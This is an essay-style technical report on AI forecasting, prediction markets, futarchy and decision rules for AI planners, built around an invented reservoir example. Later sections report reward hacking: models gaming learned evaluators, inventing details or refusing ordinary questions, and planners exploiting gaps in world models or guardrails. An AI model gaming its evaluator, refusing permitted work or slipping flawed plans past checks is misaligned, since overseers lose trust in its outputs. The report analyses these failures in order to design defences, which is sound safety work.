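A forecaster is calibrated if the events it rates at 10 per cent happen about 10 per cent of the time. Forecasts need to be calibrated to be reliable, but calibration alone does not make them useful. Suppose, again with invented figures, that floods follow 10 out of 100 reservoir releases. A model that always forecasts 10 per cent is calibrated but useless for deciding when to release water. A second model forecasts 40 per cent before 20 of the releases, 8 of which end in floods, and 2.5 per cent before the other 80, 2 of which do. It is also calibrated, but it distinguishes riskier releases from safer ones.

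The Brier score, which is the average squared error of the forecasts, captures both qualities. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Foresight Arena*, use a standard way of splitting it:

Brier score = uncertainty + calibration error − resolution

Uncertainty depends only on how often floods happen, so it is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 for both models. Neither model has any calibration error. Resolution measures how far the flood rate in each group of forecasts lies from the overall rate. It is zero for the first model and 0.2 × 0.3² + 0.8 × 0.075² = 0.0225 for the second. Subtracting resolution from uncertainty gives scores of 0.09 and 0.0675, where lower is better.

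Nechepurenko and Shuvalov calculate that if a forecaster's score is truly 0.02 better than the market's, it takes about 350 resolved forecasts to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Detecting an advantage of 0.01 takes about four times as many. An authority that made one forecast a week would need almost seven years to collect 350. It could collect them faster by pooling results from many rivers, provided the model makes similar errors on all of them.

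The test questions must also be new to the model. *ChatMacro* (Alam, Boyle and Sekhposyan, 2026) found that ChatGPT seemed to forecast US inflation about as well as existing methods when asked to simulate forecasts from the past, but its real-time forecasts were largely inaccurate and out of date. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026) describes a way to test new models without waiting for future events. Its questions were set on 1 July 2026, after the models' training data ended, and the models could search only pages published before that date. An authority could test a model on last winter's floods in the same way.

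Consistency checks can show that something is wrong with a set of forecasts without using outcomes. The chance that the gauge passes seven metres can't be greater than the chance that it passes six, and the chances of a flood and of no flood must add up to 100 per cent. Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) report in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* that AI forecasters commonly break such rules when people ask them related questions separately. They trained a small model to read a group of related forecasts, along with the reasoning behind each, and revise them together. This cut the inconsistencies by 82 to 90 per cent and improved the Brier score by 9 per cent. But a language model without that training removed every inconsistency and made the forecasts about 4 per cent worse, so consistency alone is little evidence that forecasts are accurate.

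### How well AI models forecast in late 2026

The best AI systems now answer ordinary forecasting questions about as well as the best human forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July 2026 that several systems were statistically level with superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. The institute's earlier *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* had projected parity for November.

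Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters in this comparison last made forecasts in 2024. Good Judgment has an interest in the result because it sells superforecasters' predictions. But the institute accepts that its comparison relies on a statistical extrapolation that becomes less reliable over time, and it planned a new round of human forecasts for autumn 2026.

A live contest avoids this problem. In February, the forecasting platform Metaculus (2026) said that its professional forecasters were still ahead of AI and projected that AI would pass them by mid-2027. On 5 September, an AI system won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal tournament with hundreds of entrants, and other AI systems came second and fifth, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

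ForecastBench supplies the current market price with some of its questions, so a system can do well on them by copying that price. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) examined the 527 forecasters that ForecastBench had tested by August. Of those with enough resolved questions, 442 scored worse than the market price, and none reliably beat it.

Wang and colleagues tested eight AI models on 54 questions that also had a contract on the betting site Polymarket, and hid the market prices from them. All eight did worse than the market when they could not search for information. With searching, six came close to the market's score and the best three slightly exceeded it. This result is impressive, but 54 questions are far fewer than the 350 needed to confirm a small advantage.

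Two results from that test matter to a water authority. Claude Opus 5.5 was nearly as accurate as GPT-6 Astra, but its stated probabilities differed from the actual frequencies by an average of 11 percentage points, compared with 6 for GPT-6 Astra. A guardrail that compares a probability with a fixed limit needs the probability itself to be right. Ding, Guo and Xu (2026), in *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents*, also found that leading models can differ in calibration even when they make the same predictions. In the same test as the first result, the models on average did slightly worse on weather questions than a forecaster who always answered 50 per cent.

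Very little of this evidence concerns the effects of policies. Most benchmark questions are about what will happen, whereas a decision rule requires predictions of what would change if somebody acted. The best evidence on such predictions comes from *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (Vivalt, 2026), which gave AI models the published plans of economic studies and asked them to predict the results. Almost all the studies were randomised trials, so their results measured what a treatment caused.

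GPT-6 Astra forecast 862 results from 21 papers that came out after its training data ended. Half of its errors were below 0.053 standard deviations, where one standard deviation is the usual spread of the outcome. Its mean squared error was 0.021, compared with 0.035 for guessing the average effect in the other papers and 0.040 for always guessing zero. Vivalt also asked each model for a range that should contain the result 80 per cent of the time. For five of the six models, the ranges contained the result between 75 and 83 per cent of the time.

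These results remove much of the doubt about whether language models can predict the effects of interventions at all. But they come from studies with detailed plans and outcomes that could be measured and matched to the forecast, and such studies may be the easiest to predict. The results are weaker evidence that models can predict the effects of a national policy that nobody can try on one group and withhold from another.

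Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI models about a year earlier and found that they did significantly worse on questions of the form "if this happens, how likely is that?" than on ordinary questions. The institute's researchers are now using Freeciv, a strategy game in which they can reload a saved position, change one thing and play on. They can then compare a forecast with the true causal effect.

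### Ten copies of one forecaster

An authority could try to recreate a market by letting many copies of an AI model bet against each other. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, a workshop paper by Begin, Gho and colleagues (June 2026), shows why this may achieve little. In its experiment, ten copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model, started with $100 each and traded on which of two answers to a question was true. The copies traded one after another for three rounds, each seeing the current price. They kept their winnings from one question to the next, so accurate traders gained influence, as they would in a real market.

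The market chose the right answer 67.6 per cent of the time, with a margin of error of 5.2 points, compared with 70.2 per cent for one copy working alone. That difference is too small to show that trading made the answers worse, but the experiment gives no sign that nine extra traders helped.

The copies tended to fail on the same questions. The correlation between their errors, ρ, was about 0.70, where 0 would mean unrelated errors and 1 identical ones. The number of independent forecasters that N correlated ones are worth is roughly

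N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

For ten copies this is 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.70), or about 1.4. Adding more copies barely helps, because the result cannot exceed 1/ρ, or about 1.43. Markets with 5, 20 and 40 copies were no more accurate than a single copy.

Mixing models from different developers helped more. The correlation between models from four different families was about 0.40, which makes ten forecasters equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. Giving the copies different roles, such as a sceptic or a subject expert, lowered the correlation from 0.60 to 0.44 without reducing accuracy. Making each copy's answers more random also lowered the correlation, but adding enough randomness to lower it substantially made the answers worse.

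Much of the correlation came from preference training, in which developers train a model to give answers that people or a scoring model prefer. Begin and colleagues compared the same models before and after this step. In the Tülu 3 family, the correlation rose from 0.56 to 0.80 in the model with 8 billion parameters and from 0.47 to 0.75 in the one with 70 billion. The larger model's accuracy also rose, from 68 to 78 per cent. A developer who skipped preference training to get more varied forecasters could therefore end up with less accurate ones.

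The study used only models of up to 70 billion parameters and one set of questions, designed around popular misconceptions. Models trained on the same misconceptions are especially likely to share errors on them. The questions also had known answers, so the study did not test forecasting.

Results from stronger models are mixed. When Vivalt repeated identical requests, a model's two sets of forecasts had an average correlation of about 0.97, which suggests that asking again adds little information, although the errors in forecasts are usually less correlated than the forecasts themselves. But Yuan and colleagues improved GPT-5.1's Brier score by almost 7 per cent just by combining ten runs. GPT-5.1 was also the least repeatable of the models that Vivalt tested, so combining runs of a steadier model may help less.

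Using different models doesn't help when they all rely on the same mistaken sources. In the test by Wang and colleagues, no model did better than a constant forecast of 50 per cent on 28 of the 287 questions. In one case, every published estimate of a film's opening box office was too high, and the models' searches led them to those estimates. An authority that wants independent forecasts should vary the data as well as the models, for example by giving one model the snow surveys and another the satellite images.

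Agents can also lose their independence by watching each other. To prevent this, Foresight Arena makes its forecasters lock in their predictions before they can see anyone else's. But this also stops them from learning from each other, which traders do by watching prices.

Designers can imitate a market's losses as well as its numbers. In *Decentralized Aggregation of LLM Predictions via Wagering Mechanisms*, Luo, Pennock and Wang (2026) have each AI model stake an amount w on its forecast and receive

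w × (own score − benchmark from the others' scores − c × w)

where c is a constant that makes large stakes expensive. A model that expects to beat the benchmark by A earns most by staking A / 2c, and one that expects to do worse should stake nothing. The stakes then serve as weights when the software combines the forecasts. In tests on question answering and forecasting, this worked about as well as having a central system learn the weights. It can't expose an error that all the models share, because none of them then scores worse than the others.

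### When nobody can settle the bet

Traders also lose money on a wrong forecast only if there is a result to check it against. If an exchange cancels the bets on a rejected option, a trader who was wrong to bet against that option loses nothing. Similarly, an AI model's track record shows how well it forecast the results of options the authority chose, but gives little evidence about its forecasts for rejected options unless the authority sometimes chooses at random.

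Other results arrive too late to attract traders. In *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?*, Maresca (2026) gives the example of a trader who can buy a contract for 50 cents and thinks it is worth 60. She expects to make 10 cents whether it pays out tomorrow or in five years. Over five years, 50 cents in a bond paying 4 per cent would earn slightly more, with far less risk. Maresca cites a study of 1,787 markets that found prices for distant events were noticeably biased.

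Maresca then simulated markets with AI traders. Delaying settlement from four days to two years cut the share of their wealth they invested from 75 per cent to 17. Paying interest on open bets raised that share to 62 per cent. The delay distorted prices by only 0.72 percentage points, compared with 5 to 11 in the earlier study, though AI traders may behave more rationally than people. Hanson's idea of paying traders in index fund shares should help as interest does, because their stake can grow while they wait.

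Neither remedy helps with a disaster that leaves nobody to pay or be paid. Traders will bid an asset that pays $1 unless a global catastrophe happens up towards a dollar, however large they think the risk is, because it pays in full in every future in which they are alive to collect. The problem is less extreme for a dam failure, because traders in another city could still collect, but a market price would be almost worthless as a warning of the catastrophes that davidad wants to prevent. Traders could instead bet on smaller events that tend to come first, such as leaks or failed inspections, but somebody would have to know which of these events predict a catastrophe.

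### What Optimism learned from 22 projects

Even a market that settles quickly can leave the main question open. Optimism, a network built on the Ethereum blockchain, tried futarchy in spring 2025. Its *Futarchy v1 Preliminary Findings* reports that a decision market and an existing committee, the Grants Council, each picked 5 projects from the same 22. Each chosen project would receive 100,000 of Optimism's tokens. The measure of success was the growth over 84 days in money deposited in a project on Optimism's family of networks.

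The organisers removed 4,122 suspected bots, which left 430 forecasters, most of them new to Optimism's governance. They traded with play money. The market and the council agreed on two projects. Deposits in the market's choices grew by about $32.5 million more than deposits in the council's. Most of that difference came from one project, which the council had ranked sixth, one point short of selection. The market picked the two projects that grew most, but also the worst performer chosen by either side.

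The forecasts were far too high. Traders predicted that the five winners would gain a total of about $239 million, and a commenter put the actual gain at about $31 million. The project that traders ranked first ended with nothing that counted towards the measure. Optimism suggests that traders exaggerated because they had only play money to lose, and because a high forecast could help a favoured project win a grant. The ranking was more useful than the numbers, but errors this large would be a serious weakness in a system that compared the numbers with a safety limit.

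The market also estimated each project's growth with a grant but not without one, so it didn't show how much growth a grant would add and could favour projects that were going to grow anyway. In the follow-up *S7 Grants Council Impact Analysis*, Optimism compared projects just above and below the cut-off. Grants seemed to increase deposits, but the effect was no longer statistically significant once the analysis accounted for each project's earlier growth. With only 22 very different projects, this doesn't show that the grants had no effect.

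People on the council's side objected to the measure too. A post in *Season 8 Council and Board Mandate Guidance* argues that deposits are a poor sign of whether a grant worked, and that the council had rated the market's most successful pick lower because it used tokens inefficiently. Optimism concluded that a second trial should use real money, more projects and a measure that depends less on outside events.

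### What the AI designs use instead of settlement

The AI designs don't tie up anyone's money, so a distant result deters nobody from forecasting. They still need some way to discover mistakes.

In the Open Agency Architecture, the monitor compares the river with the world model and gives the engineers a result every hour instead of one at the end of the season. If the water rises faster than any model in the set allows, they learn of the mistake before the flood. But the monitor tests the model only in the conditions that occur. A season of light snow shows almost nothing about how a deep snowpack melts, so ε, the chance that the model is wrong, will look small even if the model is wrong about deep snow.

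Scientist AI learns from past records, so it can train on floods from decades ago. Rare disasters remain a problem because the records contain so few. Suppose a model puts the yearly chance of a dam failure at 1 per cent when it is really 3 per cent. The chance of fifty years without a failure would be 61 per cent if the model were right and 22 per cent at the true rate, so fifty years without a failure would be only weak evidence that the model was right.

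Bengio and colleagues forbid choosing between versions of the predictor by their accuracy in use. The authority should therefore compare versions on outcomes their forecasts could not have influenced, such as past floods it left out of the training data or floods on rivers that other people manage.

An approval-based planner has the weakest substitute for settlement. MONA ignores the rewards that follow each step, so nothing in its training corrects an engineer who consistently misjudges the river. The authority could ask her for a flood probability with each rating and check those probabilities against the river gauge. If a model trained to copy her ratings replaces her, the authority should not build it from the same language model as the planner, since a copy that shares the planner's errors will tend to approve them.

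## Choosing among plans when forecasts contain errors

Even a predictor that passes every check makes some mistakes, and the decision rule determines how much harm they do. A rule that always picks the plan with the best forecast tends to pick one whose forecast is too optimistic.

### Why the best-looking plan disappoints

Suppose the water authority has a gate schedule that years of use have shown to be worth 1 point. An AI model proposes new schedules, all of which are really worth 0. Its estimate of each contains a random error that averages zero and has a standard deviation of 1 point. (The reservoir figures are again invented.)

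| New schedules considered | Average estimate for the best-looking one | Its true value |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 0 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 0 |

In every row, the best-looking new schedule looks better on average than the proven one. With 10 candidates, there is an 82 per cent chance that at least one looks better than the proven schedule, and with 100 it is almost certain. If the authority then chooses the best-looking schedule, it loses a point of real value, even though the model's estimates are right on average.

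*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named this effect, and *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a short proof. The winning plan, which has the highest estimate, is estimated to be worth at least as much as the truly best plan, whose own estimate is right on average. The winning plan can't be worth more than the best plan, so on average the winning plan's estimate is at least as high as its true value.

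The effect shrinks when the plans differ more in true value. If three plans are worth −1, 0 and 1, the authority picks the best one 73 per cent of the time and overestimates its choice by 0.54 points on average. If they are worth −3, 0 and 3, it picks the best one 98 per cent of the time and the average overestimate falls to 0.07. These figures come from Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction, which changed the first overestimate from 0.22 to 0.54.

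Errors that affect every plan equally cancel out when plans are compared, as they do in a welfare measure. To correct for other errors, the authority can re-estimate the winning plan's value using evidence not used to choose it. In the example, the new estimate would average 0 however many schedules the model had considered, and it would exceed 1 only 16 per cent of the time.

### Random errors and deliberate search

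Random errors make the best estimate grow slowly. Going from a thousand candidates to a million raises it only from 3.2 to 4.9. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove that the expected overestimate from choosing among K candidates is at most

√(2v ln K)

where v measures how widely the errors vary, after setting aside any error common to all the candidates. The bound requires very large errors to be rare. If the search adapts to earlier scores, they must remain rare given everything the search has learned.

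A capable planner can break that condition. Suppose one schedule in a million exploits a flaw in the river model that adds 20 points to the schedule's estimate. A random sample of 1,000 schedules has a 0.1 per cent chance of including one. A planner that can find the flaw could write such a schedule on its first attempt.

### Proposals designed to beat the market

In futarchy, proposal writers can do this search. *Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper* examines asset futarchy, in which an organisation adopts a proposal if traders expect its token to be worth more with the proposal than without it. In the essay's examples, adoption requires the token's price given adoption to be at least 2 per cent higher than its price given rejection.

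Some worthless proposals would clear that hurdle by chance. If random fluctuations in the price gap had a standard deviation of 1 per cent, each worthless proposal would have about a 2.3 per cent chance of passing, and there would be a 90 per cent chance that at least one of a hundred would pass. A proposer can get worthless proposals passed much more often than chance alone would allow.

In one of the essay's examples, a proposer requests $1 million for consulting that the organisation doesn't need. Sceptical traders think the token would be worth 98 cents if the proposal passed and $1 if it failed. The proposer offers to buy at $1.02 in the adoption market, losing 4 cents on each token if the proposal passes. If traders sell 10 million tokens, the proposer loses $400,000 but collects $1 million. Traders would have to sell 25 million to make the scheme unprofitable, and many holders who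 dislike the proposal won't sell because they still want to own the token if it passes. If the proposal fails, the exchange cancels the trades and the proposer loses almost nothing.

The essay describes four other methods:

- A proposer asks for $300,000 for work that costs $180,000 to do, and does it only if many traders bet against the proposal. If they sell just 4 million tokens, defending the price costs $120,000, so it is cheaper to defend the price and skip the work.
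- A proposer keeps the terms of a bad deal secret. A sceptic who thinks the deal is probably bad could make $26,000 by selling a million tokens, but would lose $60,000 if it turned out to be good. At a 40 per cent chance that it is good, selling loses $8,400 on average.
- A proposer asks for $600,000 for an advertising campaign before anyone knows whether a major exchange will join. The campaign loses $280,000 on average, but the price given adoption mainly reflects the cases in which the exchange joins and the campaign pays off.
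- A company that keeps the token easy to trade demands $500,000 for services worth $100,000 and threatens to leave if refused. The threat lowers the token's value given rejection to 96.5 cents, so a value of 99 cents given adoption is enough to pass.

In the threat example, traders price both outcomes correctly and the organisation still overpays, so better forecasts can't solve the problem. The essay recommends letting people who own no tokens bet against proposals, and making some decisions at random. But somebody would still have to reject threats and vague proposals before trading began. The essay concludes that asset futarchy needs a trusted gatekeeper, who could approve their own bad proposals and block other people's proposals.

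A commenter replied that traders would treat one successful raid as a sign of more to come. The commenter would value a token 5 to 10 per cent lower if its organisation approved a hire that wasted only 1 or 2 per cent. The essay's author answered that many holders would keep their tokens even at that discount, and that a large enough threat would outweigh the discount. The examples are hypothetical, so they show how the attacks could be profitable, but not how often they would be.

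### Must a planner look for the evaluator's mistakes?

An AI planner can behave like these proposers even without a consulting fee. If it chooses whichever plan its evaluator rates highest, it will tend to favor plans that the evaluator overrates. Judging plans by the engineer's present approval removes the reward for deceiving her later, but the planner can still choose a plan that she would mistakenly approve today.

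AI safety researchers disagree about whether other designs avoid this. Critics of planners that maximise ratings compare an AI system whose goal is to find plans the chief engineer would rate highly with one whose goal is to keep the town dry. Suppose each finds a schedule that looks excellent only because of an error in the river model. The system meant to keep the town dry has a reason to look for the error and drop the schedule, but the system seeking a high rating does not if the engineer would make the same mistake. These critics would give an AI system the goal itself and have it consider a few sensible plans, instead of searching every possible plan for the highest rating.

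Defenders reply that developers can't instil a goal perfectly either, so the system might end up pursuing a low reading on the bridge gauge instead. They add that considering only three plans is no safer unless there is reason to trust the process that produced them. An evaluator also doesn't have to be perfect, as long as the planner can't find the evaluator's remaining mistakes.

The critics are right that maximising ratings gives a planner a reason to seek out errors, while a system that cared about the town would try to avoid them. But nobody yet knows how to reliably make a system care about the town, so the defenders' question about where the plans come from matters for both designs.

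### Experiments with learned evaluators

Recent experiments show what happens when AI models train against an imperfect evaluator. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, trained small language models to earn high scores from a learned evaluator, then used two stronger evaluators to measure the real quality of the answers. They calculated the share of the improvement that was not real as

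1 − (gain in real quality / gain in score)

After 600 training steps, this share was between 41 and 66 per cent, depending on the model and the evaluator. Real quality levelled off but did not collapse, which Wang, Du and colleagues attribute to a penalty for moving too far from the model's original answers.

The models learned different habits depending on what their evaluator rewarded. The researchers asked them about roughly 300 studies, laws, towns and other things that don't exist. Before this training, the two models invented details 83 and 95 per cent of the time. One evaluator favoured confident detail, and models trained with it invented details 97 to 100 per cent of the time. The other favoured signs of diligence, and models trained with it invented details only 17 and 30 per cent of the time. But those models left 67 and 98 per cent of ordinary factual questions unanswered, typically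 explaining how to look up the answer instead.

Similar failures occur elsewhere. *CriticHack* (2026) shows that a robot optimised against a learned visual evaluator can complete more tasks but also handle the wrong object more often. In a test on 47 contract-analysis cases from Wahi's *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), cited in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026), exploiting the evaluation raised the pass rate from 68.1 to 100 per cent. Developers can retrain an evaluator on new human feedback, but according to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), each round helps less than the one before.

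As with forecasters, adding evaluators helps only with errors they don't share. Afrin and Shihab prove that disagreement between AI judges can't reveal a mistake they all make, so finding one requires outside evidence, such as a river gauge. They also had five judges choose among 32 answers to each of 120 maths problems. At least one answer was correct for about 37 per cent of the problems, but choosing by the average score found a correct answer only 10 per cent of the time, which was still better than a typical single judge. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) found that when AI judges share a doubt, a model trained on their verdicts learns to refuse to answer, and that using several judges doesn't prevent this.

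### Five decision rules

Suppose a planner can write a million schedules whose true values vary with a standard deviation of 1 point. One in 10,000 has a dangerous flaw that the evaluator misses, and the flaw earns that schedule a very high score. The evaluator scores the rest correctly.

| How the authority chooses | Chance of choosing a flawed schedule | Average value of a sound choice |
|---|---|---|
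| Take the highest score | Almost 100% | 4.9 |
| Choose at random from the top 1% | 1% | 2.7 |
| Choose at random from the top 10% | 0.1% | 1.8 |
| Choose at random from all schedules | 0.01% | 0 |

Choosing the schedule with the highest score is the best rule if the scores are right, but it doesn't protect against errors in them. About 100 of the million schedules are flawed, and one of those will have the highest score.

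**Accepting any plan that passes a threshold** removes the incentive to look for extreme scores. A threshold at the top 1 per cent would allow 10,000 schedules, 100 of them flawed. A planner that then picks the one that sells the most electricity might still choose a flawed schedule every time.

A threshold also gives weak protection against repeated attempts. In the earlier example, where every new schedule was worth 0, about one in six would pass a threshold of 1, so a planner that could keep submitting schedules would get a worthless one accepted after about six tries. Planners may also learn to stay just within a limit. When Wang, Du and colleagues audited every answer on which two evaluators disagreed by more than a fixed amount, they found 3.7 per cent more answers than expected with disagreements just below that amount. With random audits the excess was 0.1 per cent, though the difference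 between the two excesses could be due to chance.

**Sampling from ordinary good plans**, which AI researchers call quantilisation, limits how much selection can raise the chance of picking a flawed plan. A schedule chosen at random from the top 1 per cent is at most 100 times as likely to be flawed as one chosen at random from all the schedules. This method gives up 2.2 points of value compared with the best sound schedule. The risk grows with repeated use. If the authority chose a new schedule every day for 120 days, the chance of choosing at least one flawed schedule would be 70 per cent with the top 1 per cent and 11 per cent with the top 10 per cent. The method also works only if flawed schedules are rare to begin with, and a million schedules written by an agent that had learned to exploit the evaluator might all be flawed.

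**Discounting uncertain estimates** corrects for random errors. Smith and Winkler call this "disciplined skepticism". If plans have an average value of 0 and their true values have a standard deviation of s, the adjusted estimate is

estimate × s² / (s² + e²)

where e is the standard deviation of the error. Let s be 1. A familiar schedule with an estimate of 1 and an error of 0.5 gets an adjusted estimate of 0.8. An unusual schedule with an estimate of 2 and an error of 2 gets 0.4, so the familiar schedule wins. The authority will miss some excellent unusual plans this way, and it needs to know how large the errors are.

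Ben-Haim describes a version that needs no assumption about how the true values vary. The authority sets a minimum acceptable value and picks the plan with the highest

(estimate − minimum) / uncertainty

With a minimum of 0.5, the familiar schedule scores 1 and the unusual one scores 0.75. A board that required at least 1.5 points would have to choose the unusual schedule.

Neither calculation exposes a flaw that makes an estimate both wrong and confident. Using disagreement between evaluators as a sign of uncertainty has not helped much in tests so far. Afrin and Shihab found that penalising disagreement, or using the lowest of the judges' scores, was not clearly better than averaging them. Wang, Du and colleagues trained a model on the lower of two evaluators' scores. Independent AI judges preferred its answers to the original model's in 61 per cent of cases, compared with 67 per cent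 for a model trained on one evaluator's scores.

**Returning the choice to people** is most useful when several plans are close together or no plan meets the limit, but it takes time. If the planner shows the engineer only its three highest-scoring schedules, she will see the ones most likely to be overrated, so it should also show her a few ordinary ones for comparison. If she can't review everything, she could check schedules at random. Wang, Du and colleagues found that, with the average penalty held constant, checking 20 per cent of answers with mild penalties worked better than checking 2 per cent with severe ones. Independent AI judges preferred the answers from the more frequent checks 71 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent for those from the rare checks, which were barely better than no checks.

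### How the search affects each design

#### The Open Agency Architecture

A proof doesn't help if the search exploits a gap in the world model. Suppose the river model leaves out erosion, and that opening and closing the gates rapidly sells more electricity but wears away the ground under the dam. An AI system that learns its policy inside the model will tend to operate the gates this way, because it gives the power company what it wants and the model shows no harm. The verifier will then correctly prove that the policy meets the flood limit in the model.

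The proof must hold for every river model in the set, so the search can exploit an omission only if all the models share it, for example if nobody thought to include erosion.

The search can also make ε, the estimated chance that the model is wrong, far too low. If the model fails for only one permitted policy in 10,000, but that policy looks best to the stakeholders, the system will choose it. The authority could instead choose at random among proven policies that resemble those its operators have used before. It would sell less electricity, but its records would be a better guide to the risk.

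#### Scientist AI

A guardrail only vetoes plans, so its safety depends on who or what proposes them. Suppose it wrongly passes 1 per cent of dangerous plans. If engineers write ten schedules and one is dangerous, the guardrail will almost certainly catch it. If an AI agent submits 100 different dangerous schedules, and the guardrail's errors on them are independent, there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one will pass. An agent trained to get its plans accepted could raise that chance by learning which dangers the predictor underestimates.

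Consequence-invariant training doesn't prevent this, because a predictor with no goals can still make mistakes that others can find. The authority could limit how often an agent may resubmit a plan, and treat a series of refusals as a reason to stop the agent. Developers should also avoid training the agent on the guardrail's decisions, although an agent that never learns from refusals will waste more time on plans that can't pass.

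#### Approval-based planners

An approval-based planner chooses the option it predicts the evaluator will rate highest, so it can choose a harmful option that the evaluator mistakenly rates highly. The danger depends heavily on how much each rating covers. If the planner chooses among five gate settings, the engineer could check all five herself. A schedule of 1,000 settings has 5¹⁰⁰⁰ possible versions, and the planner could find one whose danger she would miss. Rating one small action at a time therefore helps, as long as the engineer can see where a series of small actions is leading.

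Training the evaluator on more data also helps. When Wang, Du and colleagues picked the highest-scoring of 64 answers, 42 per cent of the apparent gain was not real with evaluators trained on 5,000 comparisons, but only 17 per cent with those trained on 80,000. Whether the evaluator came from the same model family as the planner mattered much less. Evaluators scored their own family's answers slightly higher, but training planners against them did not lead to noticeably more exploitation. However, all the evaluators had learned from the same data, and the models had only 1 to 2 billion parameters, so a developer of a larger system shouldn't assume that a related evaluator is safe.

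The authority could also restrict the planner to schedules that its engineers might have written, then choose at random from the better ones. That would make it much harder to find a schedule that fools the engineer, but it would also exclude the schedule based on soil temperatures, which no engineer would have written.
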